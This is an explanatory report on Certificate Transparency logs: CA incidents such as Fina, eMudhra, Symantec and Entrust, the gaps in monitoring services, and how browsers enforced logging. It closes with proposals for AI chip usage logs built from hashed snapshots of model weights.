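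Gossip is weaker because browsers would share only tree heads. A monitor that receives two conflicting tree heads can prove that the log's operator cheated. But it doesn't have the certificate that the browser accepted, so it can't tell whether that certificate is genuine or whether a CA was involved.

Web users still depend on the honesty of log operators because most connections go unaudited. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, cites an earlier proof by Chase and Meiklejohn that a dishonest log can't present inconsistent versions without being detected, and that a broken promise leaves usable evidence. But that evidence helps only if the browser holding it checks it or passes it on.

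The analysis suggests that an inspector of a chip usage log would need signed records from the chips as well as signed tree heads from the log. With tree heads alone, the inspector could tell that the operator had changed the list, but not which chip's activity the operator was hiding.

### Is the tree worth the trouble?

Eric Rescorla, who writes Educated Guesswork, argued in 2023 that the web had built far more machinery than it was using. A signed certificate timestamp (SCT) is in effect a countersignature showing only that the log's operator has seen the certificate. If browsers trust that signature anyway, operators could sign each precertificate and publish it on an ordinary website, without a Merkle tree or a deadline. Rescorla thought this would be much simpler and no less safe for users.

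He attributes the extra machinery to the system's history. His impression is that the designers added SCTs late, and that everyone had already built the trees by the time it was clear SCTs would stay.

Logs sometimes fail by accident. In August 2023, DigiCert's log was retired after a flipped bit damaged one of its entries. That November, an outage at Cloudflare kept thousands of certificates out of the tree past the merge deadline. At least one of Google's outages also made it miss a deadline. But an outsider who holds an SCT and can't get an inclusion proof can't tell whether the certificate was lost or hidden. If browser makers excused every accident, a dishonest operator could claim to have had one.

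Emily Stark of Chrome and Ryan Hurst, who had worked on security at Google, replied to the post. Stark pointed out that Rescorla had overlooked SCT auditing. Hurst argued that the rules for logs had more to do with the health of the whole system than with trust, and that auditing had allowed Chrome to stop requiring a Google log. Rescorla changed his claim that Certificate Transparency had "more or less given up on public verifiability" to say that it provides "fairly limited public verifiability". He kept the main argument, because auditing detects an unlogged certificate only after the fact and makes Google the guarantor.

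Rescorla is right that the tree does almost nothing for a browser at the moment it connects, but it does more for the people who read the logs. If the log were a plain list, an operator could delete an old entry or show two monitors different lists, and the monitors would have no signed tree heads to prove it. The tile-based format has also made logs cheaper to run since 2023. Rescorla still considers the current system very useful, partly because many CA failures are honest mistakes that nobody tries to hide.

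### Certificates that can't exist outside a log

A new kind of certificate would use the tree in every connection. The motive is that quantum computers could eventually forge today's signatures, and the replacements are much bigger. According to *A Post-Quantum Future for Let's Encrypt*, from ISRG, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, a common signature today takes 64 bytes, while one from ML-DSA-44, one of the smaller post-quantum schemes, takes 2,420. A typical secure connection carries five signatures and two public keys. With ML-DSA-44 these would total 14,724 bytes, and at that size a meaningful share of connections fail.

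Two of the five signatures are on SCTs. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, propose a design that makes separate SCTs unnecessary by merging logging with issuance:

1. The CA checks who controls the domain, as it does now.
2. It adds the certificate's details to a log of its own, which contains everything it issues.
3. It signs the tree head, and this one signature certifies every entry in the tree.
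4. It sends the log to cosigners, who check that it is working correctly and add their signatures. Some also mirror it.
5. The site's owner receives a certificate made up of the details, an inclusion proof and the signatures.

The inclusion proof now arrives with the certificate, so the browser can check it without revealing anything to the log. An omission attack no longer works, because a certificate that isn't in the tree has no valid proof.

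An optional short form leaves out the CA's and cosigners' signatures. The browser receives trusted hashes from the tree, called landmarks, in advance and checks each certificate's inclusion proof against them. Chopra and Rathi put such a proof at about 736 bytes, the length of 23 hashes. The proof, one ML-DSA-44 signature and one public key add up to roughly 4.5 kilobytes per connection. If a browser's landmarks are out of date, the site sends the longer form instead.

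Split views remain possible in principle. A dishonest CA could build a second tree for its victims without another log operator's help, because it now runs the log itself. Cosigners should prevent this by refusing to sign a tree that conflicts with one they have already signed. The protection that the two-operator rule provides today would therefore come from the browser's rules about which cosigners count and how many it needs. This arrangement is closer than the present web system to a chip owner keeping its own log.

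The design also lets CAs and mirrors delete entries for certificates that expired long ago. This keeps the logs to a manageable size, but it would suit a chip log only if inspectors had no use for old records.

### Where the new certificates stand

As of early December 2026, Merkle Tree Certificates are still at the trial stage. IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)* listed the specification's fourth numbered revision, dated 24 May, as a working draft. Chrome and Cloudflare are testing the certificates on real traffic. TechSpot reports the test involved about 1,000 of them, each backed by an ordinary certificate in case something went wrong.

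Browser makers have largely settled on the new kind of certificate. Google (2026) announced in February that Chrome had no immediate plan to accept conventional certificates with post-quantum signatures and was developing the new kind instead. Apple has also committed to it. Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*, reports that Apple's policy includes rules on three cosignatures and seven-day validity.

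According to The Hacker News (2026), Chrome plans to invite operators who had a usable log before February 2026 to help launch the public system in the first quarter of 2027. It plans to finalise the requirements for other CAs in the third quarter.

Cloudflare intends to become a CA and issue the new certificates by the end of March 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, reported in September that Cloudflare's applications to Chrome, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla were all pending. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) brought forward its deadline for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027, saying that AI-accelerated research had made the change more urgent.

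Let's Encrypt was aiming for a test service in late 2026 and a production service in 2027. Let's Encrypt (2026) announced in November that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency would put more than €1 million into the work through the end of 2027. CAs must run the old and new systems side by side, and Feisty Duck considers the added complexity the design's main drawback.

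## Who reads the logs, and what happens when nobody does?

A certificate log only makes detection possible. Somebody still has to read the entries, recognise a false one and get the CA or the browser makers to act. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA issued twelve false certificates for an address belonging to Cloudflare. All twelve were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned about them from people outside the company, even though it runs certificate logs itself and offers its customers a monitoring service.

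### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare uses the address 1.1.1.1 for its public DNS resolver, a service that looks up the network addresses of websites for millions of devices. Some devices encrypt these lookups and need a certificate to check that Cloudflare is really answering. A device can't look up the resolver's name before it has reached a resolver, so the certificate has to contain the numerical address.

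Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the CA, Fina (Financijska agencija), issued the first certificate on 18 February 2024 and revoked it 33 minutes later. Fina revoked four others within five minutes, but the remaining seven stayed valid for 9 to 102 days. Most of the other names on the certificates, such as test1.hr, did not exist, and one certificate named a fictional company, TEST D.D. Fina said its staff had been testing the live issuing system and had entered the wrong address.

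Outsiders raised the alarm in September 2025 (times are in UTC):

- **1 September, 05:23:** Someone posts about a possible unauthorised certificate on the forum Hacker News.
- **2 September, 04:50:** Cloudflare receives a report through its programme for security researchers, and its staff misjudge it.
- **3 September, 02:35:** A second report arrives the same way, and staff misjudge that one too.
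- **3 September, 10:59:** Someone reports the certificates on a public mailing list, where the right team sees the message. Cloudflare declares an incident at 12:08.
- **3 September, 21:27:** Microsoft tells Cloudflare that it is blocking the certificates.
- **4 September, 06:33:** Fina revokes the last of the three certificates that are still valid.

Misjudging the two reports delayed the response by about 30 hours. Once Cloudflare had declared an incident, Fina's last certificate was revoked in less than 19 hours. Most of the delay came earlier, when the entries were public but nobody at Cloudflare was looking at them.

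Cloudflare admitted to three failures in its monitoring. Its system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare might have missed such alerts anyway, because it had no adequate filter for them and manages too many names for staff to review every new certificate by hand. It had also not turned on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy.

### Why Cloudflare called it luck

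To exploit one of the certificates, an attacker would have needed its private key, a victim whose device trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic to 1.1.1.1.

Fina said the keys had never left its own systems and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare had no way to verify this. Fina was on Microsoft's list of trusted CAs and on an official EU list, but Apple, Mozilla, Chrome and Android did not trust it by default. The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) concluded that the danger was limited to people using software that relies on Microsoft's list, such as the Edge browser.

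Cloudflare also searched past internet routing announcements and found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic meant for 1.1.1.1. That search would probably have missed an attacker already on the path between a user and Cloudflare. Cloudflare has no evidence that anyone misused the certificates, but it can't rule that out.

It was lucky that Fina logged the certificates at all. Browsers generally require SCTs, but most DNS software doesn't, so an unlogged certificate for 1.1.1.1 would have worked there just as well. An attacker targeting DNS users would have had no reason to log it. In its explanation, Fina seems to treat publishing the certificates as part of the mistake, though Cloudflare pointed out that publishing test certificates is not an error.

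### What happened to Fina

In Fina's account on Mozilla's public incident tracker, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic raised the total to 13. The extra certificate was for 2.2.2.2, an address belonging to the software company Oracle. An outsider pointed out that Fina had omitted it from its first report.

Youfu Zhang reported the 1.1.1.1 certificates to a Mozilla mailing list on 3 September. Zhang (2025), *Incident Report*, contains the discussion. By the end of the next day, other participants had also listed Fina certificates for private network addresses, for names without a domain ending and for names with spaces in them, and one participant said that a full list of Fina's mistakes would take a long time.

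According to Perincic, Fina's rules had allowed test certificates on the live system since June 2019. Its staff checked a sample of customers' certificates but left out the test certificates. Fina also had no working software to check a certificate's format before signing it. Perincic blamed staff turnover, weak training and poorly defined procedures. When asked whether Fina logged everything, he said that it logged almost all its website certificates, but that 33 valid ones for payment services were not in any log.

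External auditors had also missed the problem. Unmitigated Risk mentions that auditors of another CA, Entrust, were supposed to review roughly 3% of its certificates. A random sample of that size would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one of Fina's 13 certificates. A public log lets outsiders check every logged certificate if they choose to.

Croatia's supervisor for such services demanded a new audit by a firm that had never audited Fina. The Czech firm TayllorCox delivered its report in February 2026, and Fina then said it had completed all its planned corrections. The incident record, which runs to early 2026, doesn't show Microsoft dropping Fina from its list. Mozilla couldn't impose that penalty because it had never trusted Fina.

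In March 2026, Microsoft proposed stricter rules for all the CAs it trusts. From April, CAs would have to disclose every incident publicly, and Microsoft planned to keep its own list of approved logs at a later date (Goodley, 2026, *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation*). The presentation does not mention Fina.

### Why the owner of a name is the best reader

Zhang, who had only the log entries, wrote that the certificates "appear to be mis-issued" and that Fina's customers were highly unlikely to have shown control of 1.1.1.1. Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare could confirm that Fina had no permission. Another participant, Watson Ladd, found one more certificate that looked suspicious, but wished he had a genuine one to compare it with.

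Anyone reading a log can spot a certificate with a space in the domain name, because the error is in the certificate itself. When the name is written correctly, usually only the domain's owner can tell whether the certificate was requested, because the owner knows which certificates it ordered.

The owner of a website also has a reason to check the logs. A false certificate for a shop's website puts the shop's customers and reputation at risk, while a stranger gains little from finding it. Out of millions of new entries a day, the shop needs to see only the few with its own domain name on them. If it renews its certificate every few months with one CA, a message about a certificate from a different CA should stand out at once, even to someone who doesn't know how the logs work.

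All this assumes that the shop has signed up for the alerts and that somebody reads them. Many small sites have no one in charge of certificates. A large company may have several departments and suppliers ordering certificates in its name, so no single person knows which ones are genuine, and the alert about a false certificate arrives among thousands of routine ones.

The number of alerts will grow. Unmitigated Risk reports that CAs and browser makers agreed in April 2025 to cut the maximum life of a certificate to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. A site that renews only when it has to will go from about two certificates a year to about eight. People tend to stop reading messages that are nearly always harmless, so site owners will increasingly need software that compares each new certificate with their own orders and reports only the mismatches.

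Searches can also miss unusual certificates. Researchers examined five monitoring services in 2018 and found that three searched only the fields that hold domain names. Someone who relied on one of those three could have missed a certificate for a numerical address such as 1.1.1.1.

### What the monitoring services missed

That examination was part of the first systematic study of monitors, *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* by Li, Lin and colleagues (2019). They collected figures from 88 public logs and tested the search services crt.sh, SSLMate, Censys, Google's monitor and Facebook's monitor on 6,000 websites.

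The researchers first obtained 102 certificates from Let's Encrypt for their own test sites, then searched for them using monitoring services. Four services returned all 102 within eight hours of logging. Facebook's monitor was still missing 21 in early February 2019, about four weeks after the researchers began.

The researchers had no complete list to compare against for other people's websites, so they pooled the answers from all five services and measured how much of the pool each one missed. The table gives the results for the 1,000 most popular sites and for 1,000 sites picked at random from those ranked between 500,000 and one million.

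| Service | Certificates missed, most popular sites | Certificates missed, less popular sites |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 0.9% |
| Google | 52.3% | 6.7% |

No service returned a complete set of certificates for every site in either group. The pooled results were probably incomplete too, because for the popular sites, the fifth service added 5,743 certificates that the first four had missed.

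The gaps had several causes:

- crt.sh had a backlog, and some certificates had been waiting in it for days or even more than a year.
- Google's monitor often failed to return certificates that were in the logs only as precertificates.
- Censys had lost entries from particular dates and told the researchers that a data migration might be to blame.
- SSLMate refused searches for four domains shared by many customers, such as amazonaws.com, apparently to protect those customers' privacy. This makes its 47.1% look worse than it was for an ordinary owner.
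- Censys and Facebook limited the number of results per search, which affected a few very large sites.

The missing certificates were public in the logs, but the services that owners relied on did not return them. Li and colleagues found no fault in the logs themselves. The study also found no attacker exploiting these gaps, and a small site that used Censys or crt.sh would nearly always have received a full list. But large sites, which are more attractive targets, had the least complete results.

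The owner of a site can't easily notice such a gap, because a search that misses a false certificate looks the same as one that finds nothing wrong. Entries in the Merkle tree are in order of arrival, not sorted by name, so no short proof can show that a service has returned every certificate for a name. Unmitigated Risk calls for investment in "verifiable indices", meant to make such searches checkable. Li and colleagues suggest regular tests instead, in which CAs issue harmless certificates for test domains and auditors check whether each service finds them.

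### The cost of reading everything

A site owner who doesn't want to depend on a service can read the logs directly. In 2018, Chrome required every certificate to be in at least one Google log, so a monitor could cover nearly everything by reading the nine Google logs that Chrome then accepted. Those nine logs grew by about 5 million records a day, which took up 28.29 gigabytes. Reading all 50 logs that held trusted certificates and were still available meant downloading about 44 gigabytes a day. Li and colleagues concluded that this was impractical for ordinary site owners.

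Most site owners could handle the download. Twenty-eight gigabytes spread over a day is a little under 3 megabits per second, which a home connection can carry, and an owner could discard the entries about other people's sites. But the software has to run without interruption, cope with badly formed certificates and keep up as operators open new logs every year, which is a lot of work for a small business, such as a bakery, that wants to know about two or three certificates.

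The volume has grown since. *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (2021), an extended version of the study, reports a minimum of more than 7 million records a day in 2020, although its tests of the five services date from 2018 and January 2019. By July 2026, Sectigo's Tiger2026h2 log was gaining more than 10 million certificates a day. If records are still the size they were in 2018, that one log produces almost 60 gigabytes a day.

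Reading only Google's logs no longer works either, because Chrome has dropped the rule that made those logs sufficient. Under the two-operator rule that replaced it, a monitor can skip any one operator's logs and still see every certificate that Chrome accepts, provided that the operators run their logs honestly. If it skips two operators, it could miss a certificate that is only in their logs.

In practice, most domain owners depend on a few organisations to read all the logs for them. Even Cloudflare, which runs its own monitor, used Sectigo's crt.sh to investigate the Fina certificates because it was easier to search.

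### A flaw that was nobody's job to find

In October 2026 researchers discovered a flaw in eight intermediate certificates, which a CA uses to sign other certificates. The Indian CA eMudhra had created them for its own use in April 2025, and six of the eight were for websites. Site owners would not have found the flaw by searching for their sites' names.

The public key in such a certificate is calculated from the private key. Working backwards is impractical if the private key is a huge random number, but eMudhra's private keys were all below 256, and one was 4. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) describes recovering all eight keys on a laptop in less than a second by trying each possible value. Anyone who did the same could have issued a certificate for any website.

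A researcher called Wayne reported the keys on 17 October. By then the flawed certificates had been public for about 18 months, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*. Chrome and Firefox blocked them the same day, Apple on 19 October, and Microsoft on 20 October.

*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident, reports that the logs contained no website certificates signed with the six keys. Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari reject unlogged certificates, so nobody could have used the keys to attack people through those browsers unless at least two log operators had helped to hide the evidence. Unlike DigiNotar's own records, the logs were not under the CA's control, so the absence of entries was good evidence.

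Nobody can say the same about other software. Helme lists command-line tools, programming languages and the programs that install software updates, most of which accept certificates without checking for SCTs. An attacker could have forged an unlogged certificate for a site that distributes updates and used it to send people malicious code, and there is no way to know whether anyone did.

The flaw was easy to find for anyone who thought to check for it. In *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*, Hanno (2026) describes nearly finding it. He develops badkeys, a free tool that looks for insecure public keys, and regularly ran it on a collection that included every certificate in a public database of CAs. In November 2025 a user named Theo Buehler suggested checking for very small private keys. Hanno agreed and wrote a script that generated the keys for values up to 16, so he already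 had one of eMudhra's private keys on his laptop. But he did not add those keys to the tool's blocklist, and someone else found the problem eleven months later. By 22 October 2026 eMudhra was closing its website certificate business, according to *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026).

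## Why did certificate authorities agree to be logged?

Certificate authorities (CAs) log their certificates because browsers stopped accepting unlogged ones. Google's Chrome began requiring logging for a small group of certificates in 2015 and for all new ones in 2018. Apple followed later that year, and Firefox in 2025. No law required logging, and CAs had little to gain from it until browsers made it necessary for their customers' websites to work.

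### Work without a reward

A CA that adopted logging had to change how it issued certificates and depend on outside log operators for signed certificate timestamps (SCTs). Educated Guesswork points out that logging its certificates doesn't make a CA's own customers safer, because an attacker who wants a false certificate for their sites can try another CA. Logging mostly makes the CA's own mistakes easier to find, which doesn't help it attract customers.

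Some customers wanted to keep their certificates out of the logs. A certificate for an unannounced product can reveal the product's name, and certificates for internal servers can give an attacker a partial map of a company's network. Until June 2026, DigiCert let customers turn off logging for branding, privacy or security reasons.

Google could force certificate authorities to log their certificates by making Chrome reject unlogged ones. But doing this in 2013 would have blocked nearly every secure website, and people would have switched browsers. Educated Guesswork compares the plan to playing chicken with the authorities. The threat became credible only once very few sites lacked logged certificates, because users blame the browser if one site in five fails to load but blame the site if only one in ten thousand does.

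Google therefore made logging easier for CAs. SCTs kept issuance fast, and Google ran logs itself so that CAs didn't have to. Google could also have used its web crawler to find and log certificates issued by uncooperative CAs. That would have made the certificates public, but the websites would still have had no proof of logging to show the browser.

### How browsers phased in the rule

The requirement spread over eleven years.

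| Starting date | Who set the rule | Certificates covered | Consequence of not complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2015 | Chrome | Extended-validation certificates | Chrome hides the company's name |
| 1 June 2016 | Chrome | New certificates from Symantec | Chrome may show a warning |
| After 30 April 2018 | Chrome | All new public web certificates | Chrome shows a full-page warning |
| After 15 October 2018 | Apple | All new public web certificates | Apple's software rejects the certificate |
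| February 2025 | Firefox for desktop | Certificates from CAs that Mozilla trusts | Firefox rejects the certificate |
| 15 June 2026 | Chrome's rules for CAs | All public web certificates, even those not meant for browsers | Google may penalise the CA |

For an extended-validation (EV) certificate, the CA also checks the legal identity of the company behind the site. Browsers at the time showed the company's name in green next to the address, and companies paid extra for this. If an EV certificate lacked SCTs, Chrome removed the name but still loaded the page. This policy carried almost no risk for Google, but CAs stood to lose a feature of their most expensive product.

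Google announced in October 2016 that the rule would cover all new certificates a year later, then extended the deadline to April 2018. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (Chuat, Abdou and colleagues, 2019) notes that Chrome requires SCTs for every certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Older certificates kept working, so no site owner had to replace one early. However, a dishonest CA could have evaded the rule by backdating a false certificate. This loophole had closed by mid-2021, because certificates issued before the deadline could last at most 39 months.

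Firefox began requiring certificates to be logged nearly seven years after Chrome did. By then, any CA whose certificates worked in Chrome and Safari was already logging them, so Mozilla ran little risk of breaking websites. Before the change, an attacker could still have used an unlogged certificate against Firefox users.

### What Chrome requires now

Chrome still requires SCTs from two different operators, plus a third SCT for certificates valid for more than 180 days. New certificates will stop needing the third in March 2027, when their maximum lifetime falls to 100 days.

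When Chrome checks the SCTs embedded in a certificate, at least one must come from a log that Chrome still approves. The others may come from retired logs, provided that the logs signed them before retiring. Without this allowance, retiring a log could break websites through no fault of their operators.

Apple keeps its own list of approved logs. *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) contains a draft rule that logs must accept certificates from every CA that Mozilla trusts for websites at the time the log opens or gains approval. A CA that wants its certificates to work everywhere must choose logs that satisfy all the browser makers.

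Until 2026, Chrome's rules allowed a CA to issue an unlogged certificate, but the certificate didn't work in the browser. Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required every CA that Chrome trusts to submit each precertificate to at least one approved log before issuing the final certificate. The policy only recommends logging the final certificate as well, although DigiCert's notice to customers describes both as required. DigiCert stopped letting customers opt out of logging two weeks before the deadline. It advised customers who wanted to keep names out of the logs to use private certificates, which browsers don't trust by default and CAs don't have to log.

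The new rule should help monitors find certificates for DNS services and other software that doesn't check SCTs. But Chrome can't enforce it automatically, because it never receives certificates that only other programs use. Google has to learn of any violation some other way and then decide what to do. The rule also doesn't bind CAs that Chrome doesn't trust, such as Fina, which issued the false certificates for 1.1.1.1.

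### How the logs exposed Symantec

Symantec, which owned the Thawte brand, was the first large CA to get into serious trouble because of the logs. On 14 September 2015, Thawte issued an EV precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google hadn't requested. Google found it in the logs and announced it publicly four days later. Symantec said that employees had created it during an internal test and that it had never left the company's control. The precertificate was valid for only one day. Chrome's EV rule had been in force for less than nine months, and without it Symantec wouldn't have needed to log the precertificate.

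Symantec dismissed several employees and published a report on 23 test certificates that it had issued without the knowledge of the domain owners, who included Google and the browser maker Opera. Google's staff then found more in the logs within a few minutes. Symantec investigated again and, on 12 October, reported another 164 certificates for 76 registered domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

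Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team called it concerning that a CA could not assess the scale of such a long-running problem even after an audit. Google demanded an outside security audit and told Symantec to log all its new certificates from 1 June 2016, almost two years before it applied the same rule to other CAs. Most of the certificates involved in the problem had not been EV, so logging all types would have given outsiders a much better view of it.

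The logs led to a second investigation in January 2017. Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring service SSLMate, found more than a hundred suspicious Symantec certificates, including some for example.com, a domain reserved for documentation. They came from CrossCert, a South Korean company that Symantec had authorised to check applicants and issue certificates in its name. Browser makers asked further questions and learned that at least four outside companies had this access and that Symantec had not supervised them properly.

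In March, the Chrome team said the problem had grown from 127 certificates to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated and insisted that only 127 had been misissued. Symantec was counting the certificates it had found to be faulty, while Google was counting those that had relied on the partners' checks. The logs couldn't settle the argument because they show which certificates a CA has issued, but not how carefully anyone checked the applicants.

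### Removing a CA that many sites depend on

Browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days, but Symantec had far more customers. Removing it overnight would have blocked a large number of legitimate websites. Chrome's final plan, which Google published in the summer of 2017, spread the removal over more than a year:

- **1 December 2017:** Chrome stops accepting new certificates from Symantec's old systems. DigiCert, which had bought Symantec's certificate business for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert, takes over issuance.
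- **April 2018:** Chrome 66 rejects Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016.
- **October 2018:** Chrome 70 rejects all remaining certificates from the old systems.

The June 2016 cut-off was the day Symantec had to start logging its certificates, so the certificates that Chrome accepted for longer were the ones outsiders could inspect.

Mozilla planned to finish its own removal in October 2018 but postponed it to December because more than 1% of the million most popular websites were still using the old certificates, even though the sites' owners had had over a year's notice. The delay shows how hard it is for a browser maker to impose this penalty on a large CA, even when the evidence is strong.

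### Entrust and the use of log dates

Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another long-established CA. That March, Entrust had disclosed that more than 26,000 of its EV certificates lacked a required field. It considered the error harmless, kept issuing such certificates at first, and was slow to revoke them. Google cited several years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, but did not accuse Entrust of helping an attacker.

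The missing field was visible in the certificates, so anyone could use the logs to check how many of these certificates Entrust had issued and whether it was still issuing them. But Google based its decision mostly on how Entrust had handled its mistakes, which was recorded in public incident reports rather than in the logs.

The logs also supplied the dates Chrome used to enforce the decision. Chrome rejects an Entrust certificate if its earliest SCT is dated after 11 November 2024. Certificates with earlier SCTs continued to work until they expired, so site owners, unlike Symantec's customers, didn't have to replace them early. Chrome's policy now makes this the normal way to withdraw trust from a CA.

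The issue date printed on a certificate is a weaker basis for a cut-off because the CA writes it. In 2016, browser makers discovered that the Chinese CA WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated hash function. The date on an SCT comes from the log, so a CA would need a log operator's help to falsify it. Windows relies on the printed date, and in August 2024 Microsoft used it to restrict GLOBALTRUST 2020, a root certificate from an Austrian CA (Microsoft, 2024).

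Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in early 2025. In both cases, a competitor took over the customers. A company that loses a browser's trust can therefore lose its whole business in public web certificates, even when it remains free to issue them.

### Why refusing certificates works

Removing a CA takes months of investigation and argument. But a browser can reject an unlogged certificate in a fraction of a second, because nobody has to find out why it wasn't logged or decide whether the CA deserves a penalty.

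The refusal also comes before the visitor sends a password or reads a page, so an attacker can't use an unlogged certificate in that browser. An honest site owner whose new certificate doesn't work will ask the CA to fix it, and the CA loses the customer if it can't. Hardly anyone will pay for a website certificate that Chrome rejects, so CAs have a commercial reason to log their certificates even if logging doesn't attract buyers.

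Each CA that starts logging reduces the number of sites that a browser would break by requiring it. The next browser can then add the requirement with little disruption, as Firefox did, which gives the remaining CAs even more reason to comply. The hard part was getting enough CAs to log in the first place. Google could do this because it had the most popular browser and was willing to run logs, but AI chips have no obvious equivalent of the browser.

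Even Chrome does not always require certificates to be logged. To check SCTs, it needs an up-to-date list of approved logs, which Google publishes every day. If a copy of Chrome has received neither a security update nor a new list for 70 days, it stops checking SCTs, because an outdated browser would otherwise reject good certificates that used newer logs. Company administrators can also turn off the requirement in some circumstances.

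### A few companies set the terms

The same power lets browser makers impose rules that CAs oppose. CAs and browser makers negotiate common standards in an industry group, the CA/Browser Forum, but each browser maker can add its own. In September 2019, the forum's CAs voted down a proposal to reduce the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. A few months later, Apple announced that it would reject certificates issued on or after 1 September 2020 if they lasted longer than 398 days, and the CAs complied.

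Google does consult CAs. According to CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026), Google circulated the first draft of the 2026 policy in October 2025, answered about 80 questions from more than 20 CAs, and published the final version 109 days after the first draft. Some objections have had an effect. Google Chrome's *Moving Forward, Together* says that Google first proposed to remove each root certificate after 7 years and extended this to 15 after hearing from CAs and studying the data. But Google makes the final decision, and a CA that disagrees can only comply or do without Chrome's users.

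CAs also complain that the browser makers' demands conflict. At the March 2026 meeting, a CA representative said that satisfying so many different requirements for policy documents was becoming harder. Apple's representative replied that the browser makers coordinate where they can but have their own goals.

Many of the demands have little to do with logging. From September 2027, Chrome will normally accept at most two root certificates from each CA. For audit periods starting in July 2027 or later, Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* requires CAs to obtain detailed reports on their security controls and how the auditors tested them. Even a small omission can lead to a public incident report. In one such report, *Let's Encrypt* (aaron, 2026), Let's Encrypt admits that it missed Chrome's deadline for adding a statement of compliance to its policy document.

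The European Union has challenged this arrangement with a law, adopted in 2024, that requires browsers to recognise a type of website certificate from issuers that European governments supervise. Supporters wanted Europe to depend less on the decisions of a few browser makers, most of them American. Hundreds of security researchers objected to a draft in 2023, warning that it would keep browsers from acting quickly against a bad issuer and could help governments intercept traffic. The final text includes a statement that browser makers remain free to protect web security as they see fit.

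The concern about concentrated power is reasonable, because a CA cannot appeal a browser maker's decision to an independent body. But official supervision has not been a reliable substitute, since Fina was on the EU's list of trusted issuers.

### Software that doesn't check

Outside the major browsers, many programs rely on the operating system to validate certificates. Microsoft has been working for several years on a Windows check that certificates have been logged.

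Sokol and Bakliwal announced in *Microsoft CA/B Forum F2F 60* that Microsoft would start auditing certificates for SCTs on 1 February 2024 and intended to enforce the requirement later. Bakliwal (2024) said in *Microsoft CA/B Forum F2F 61* that the target for other applications to begin enforcing it was the end of 2024. Microsoft would initially base its list of approved logs on Apple's and Google's.

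In August 2024, Microsoft was still testing the feature by recording results without blocking anything. It planned to let individual programs opt in to enforcement once the check proved reliable. In February 2025, Microsoft (2025) still described the feature as planned for an upcoming Windows release. The check looks for two SCTs from different logs, but Microsoft's description does not say they must come from different operators. If one operator ran both logs, that operator alone could help a CA hide a certificate.

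Microsoft's rules for CAs have changed more than its software. An older version of the *Program Requirements* allowed new root certificates to last up to 25 years and did not require CAs to log anything. In March 2026, Goodley proposed a limit of 10 years for new roots, along with separate roots for websites, email and software signing. Both changes were due to take effect on 1 July. If an attacker steals a root's private key, these changes reduce how many certificates are at risk and for how long.

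Details of Microsoft's planned list of approved logs were due in September. None of the March proposals would make Windows programs reject unlogged certificates. Such a rule needs a list of approved logs, but the list has no effect on programs that don't check for SCTs. A CA that Microsoft trusts but Chrome doesn't can therefore still issue an unlogged certificate that those programs will accept.

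## What would a chip usage log record?

A certificate log holds the certificates themselves, so it contains the evidence that a false certificate was issued. An entry in a chip usage log can only be a claim about something a chip did, and the event is over by the time anyone reads it. Other evidence has to link the claim to the chip, and the main proposals draw it from different sources: fingerprints of the models in the chips' memory, readings from a protected counter, recordings of network traffic, or simply the data centre operator's word.

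None of these proposals describes a finished system, but each would produce short records or hashes that a public log could hold.

### Snapshots of a model in training

An AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts step by step. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a portion of the weights, often millions or billions of them. Every training step changes these numbers, which makes them a trace of all the training so far. Shavit proposes using them as a fingerprint:

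1. At a random moment, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) briefly freezes the chip.
2. The firmware copies the weights from the chip's memory to storage that the owner controls.
3. It calculates a hash of the weights, which becomes the log entry.
4. It either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it with the chip's private key and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it sends the hash, the chip can't resume work until the server confirms receipt.

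The timing of snapshots has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in the weights of an innocent model just beforehand. Pausing a chip for a snapshot can hold up all the other chips in the training run, so snapshots should be rare. Shavit's calculations assume an average of one per chip every ten days.

The verifier sees only the hash, which reveals nothing about the model. To explain the hash, the owner must produce a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings, the starting value for the program's random numbers, and copies of the whole model saved during training.

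The owner first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript, then later loads the transcript itself into a small group of isolated computers that both sides trust. Software there repeats short stretches of the training, from one saved copy of the model to the next, and checks that the results nearly match. Small hardware differences add up, so they won't be identical. If the transcript passes and leads to the weights in the snapshot, the verifier can use it to check how much computing the run took or what data went into it.

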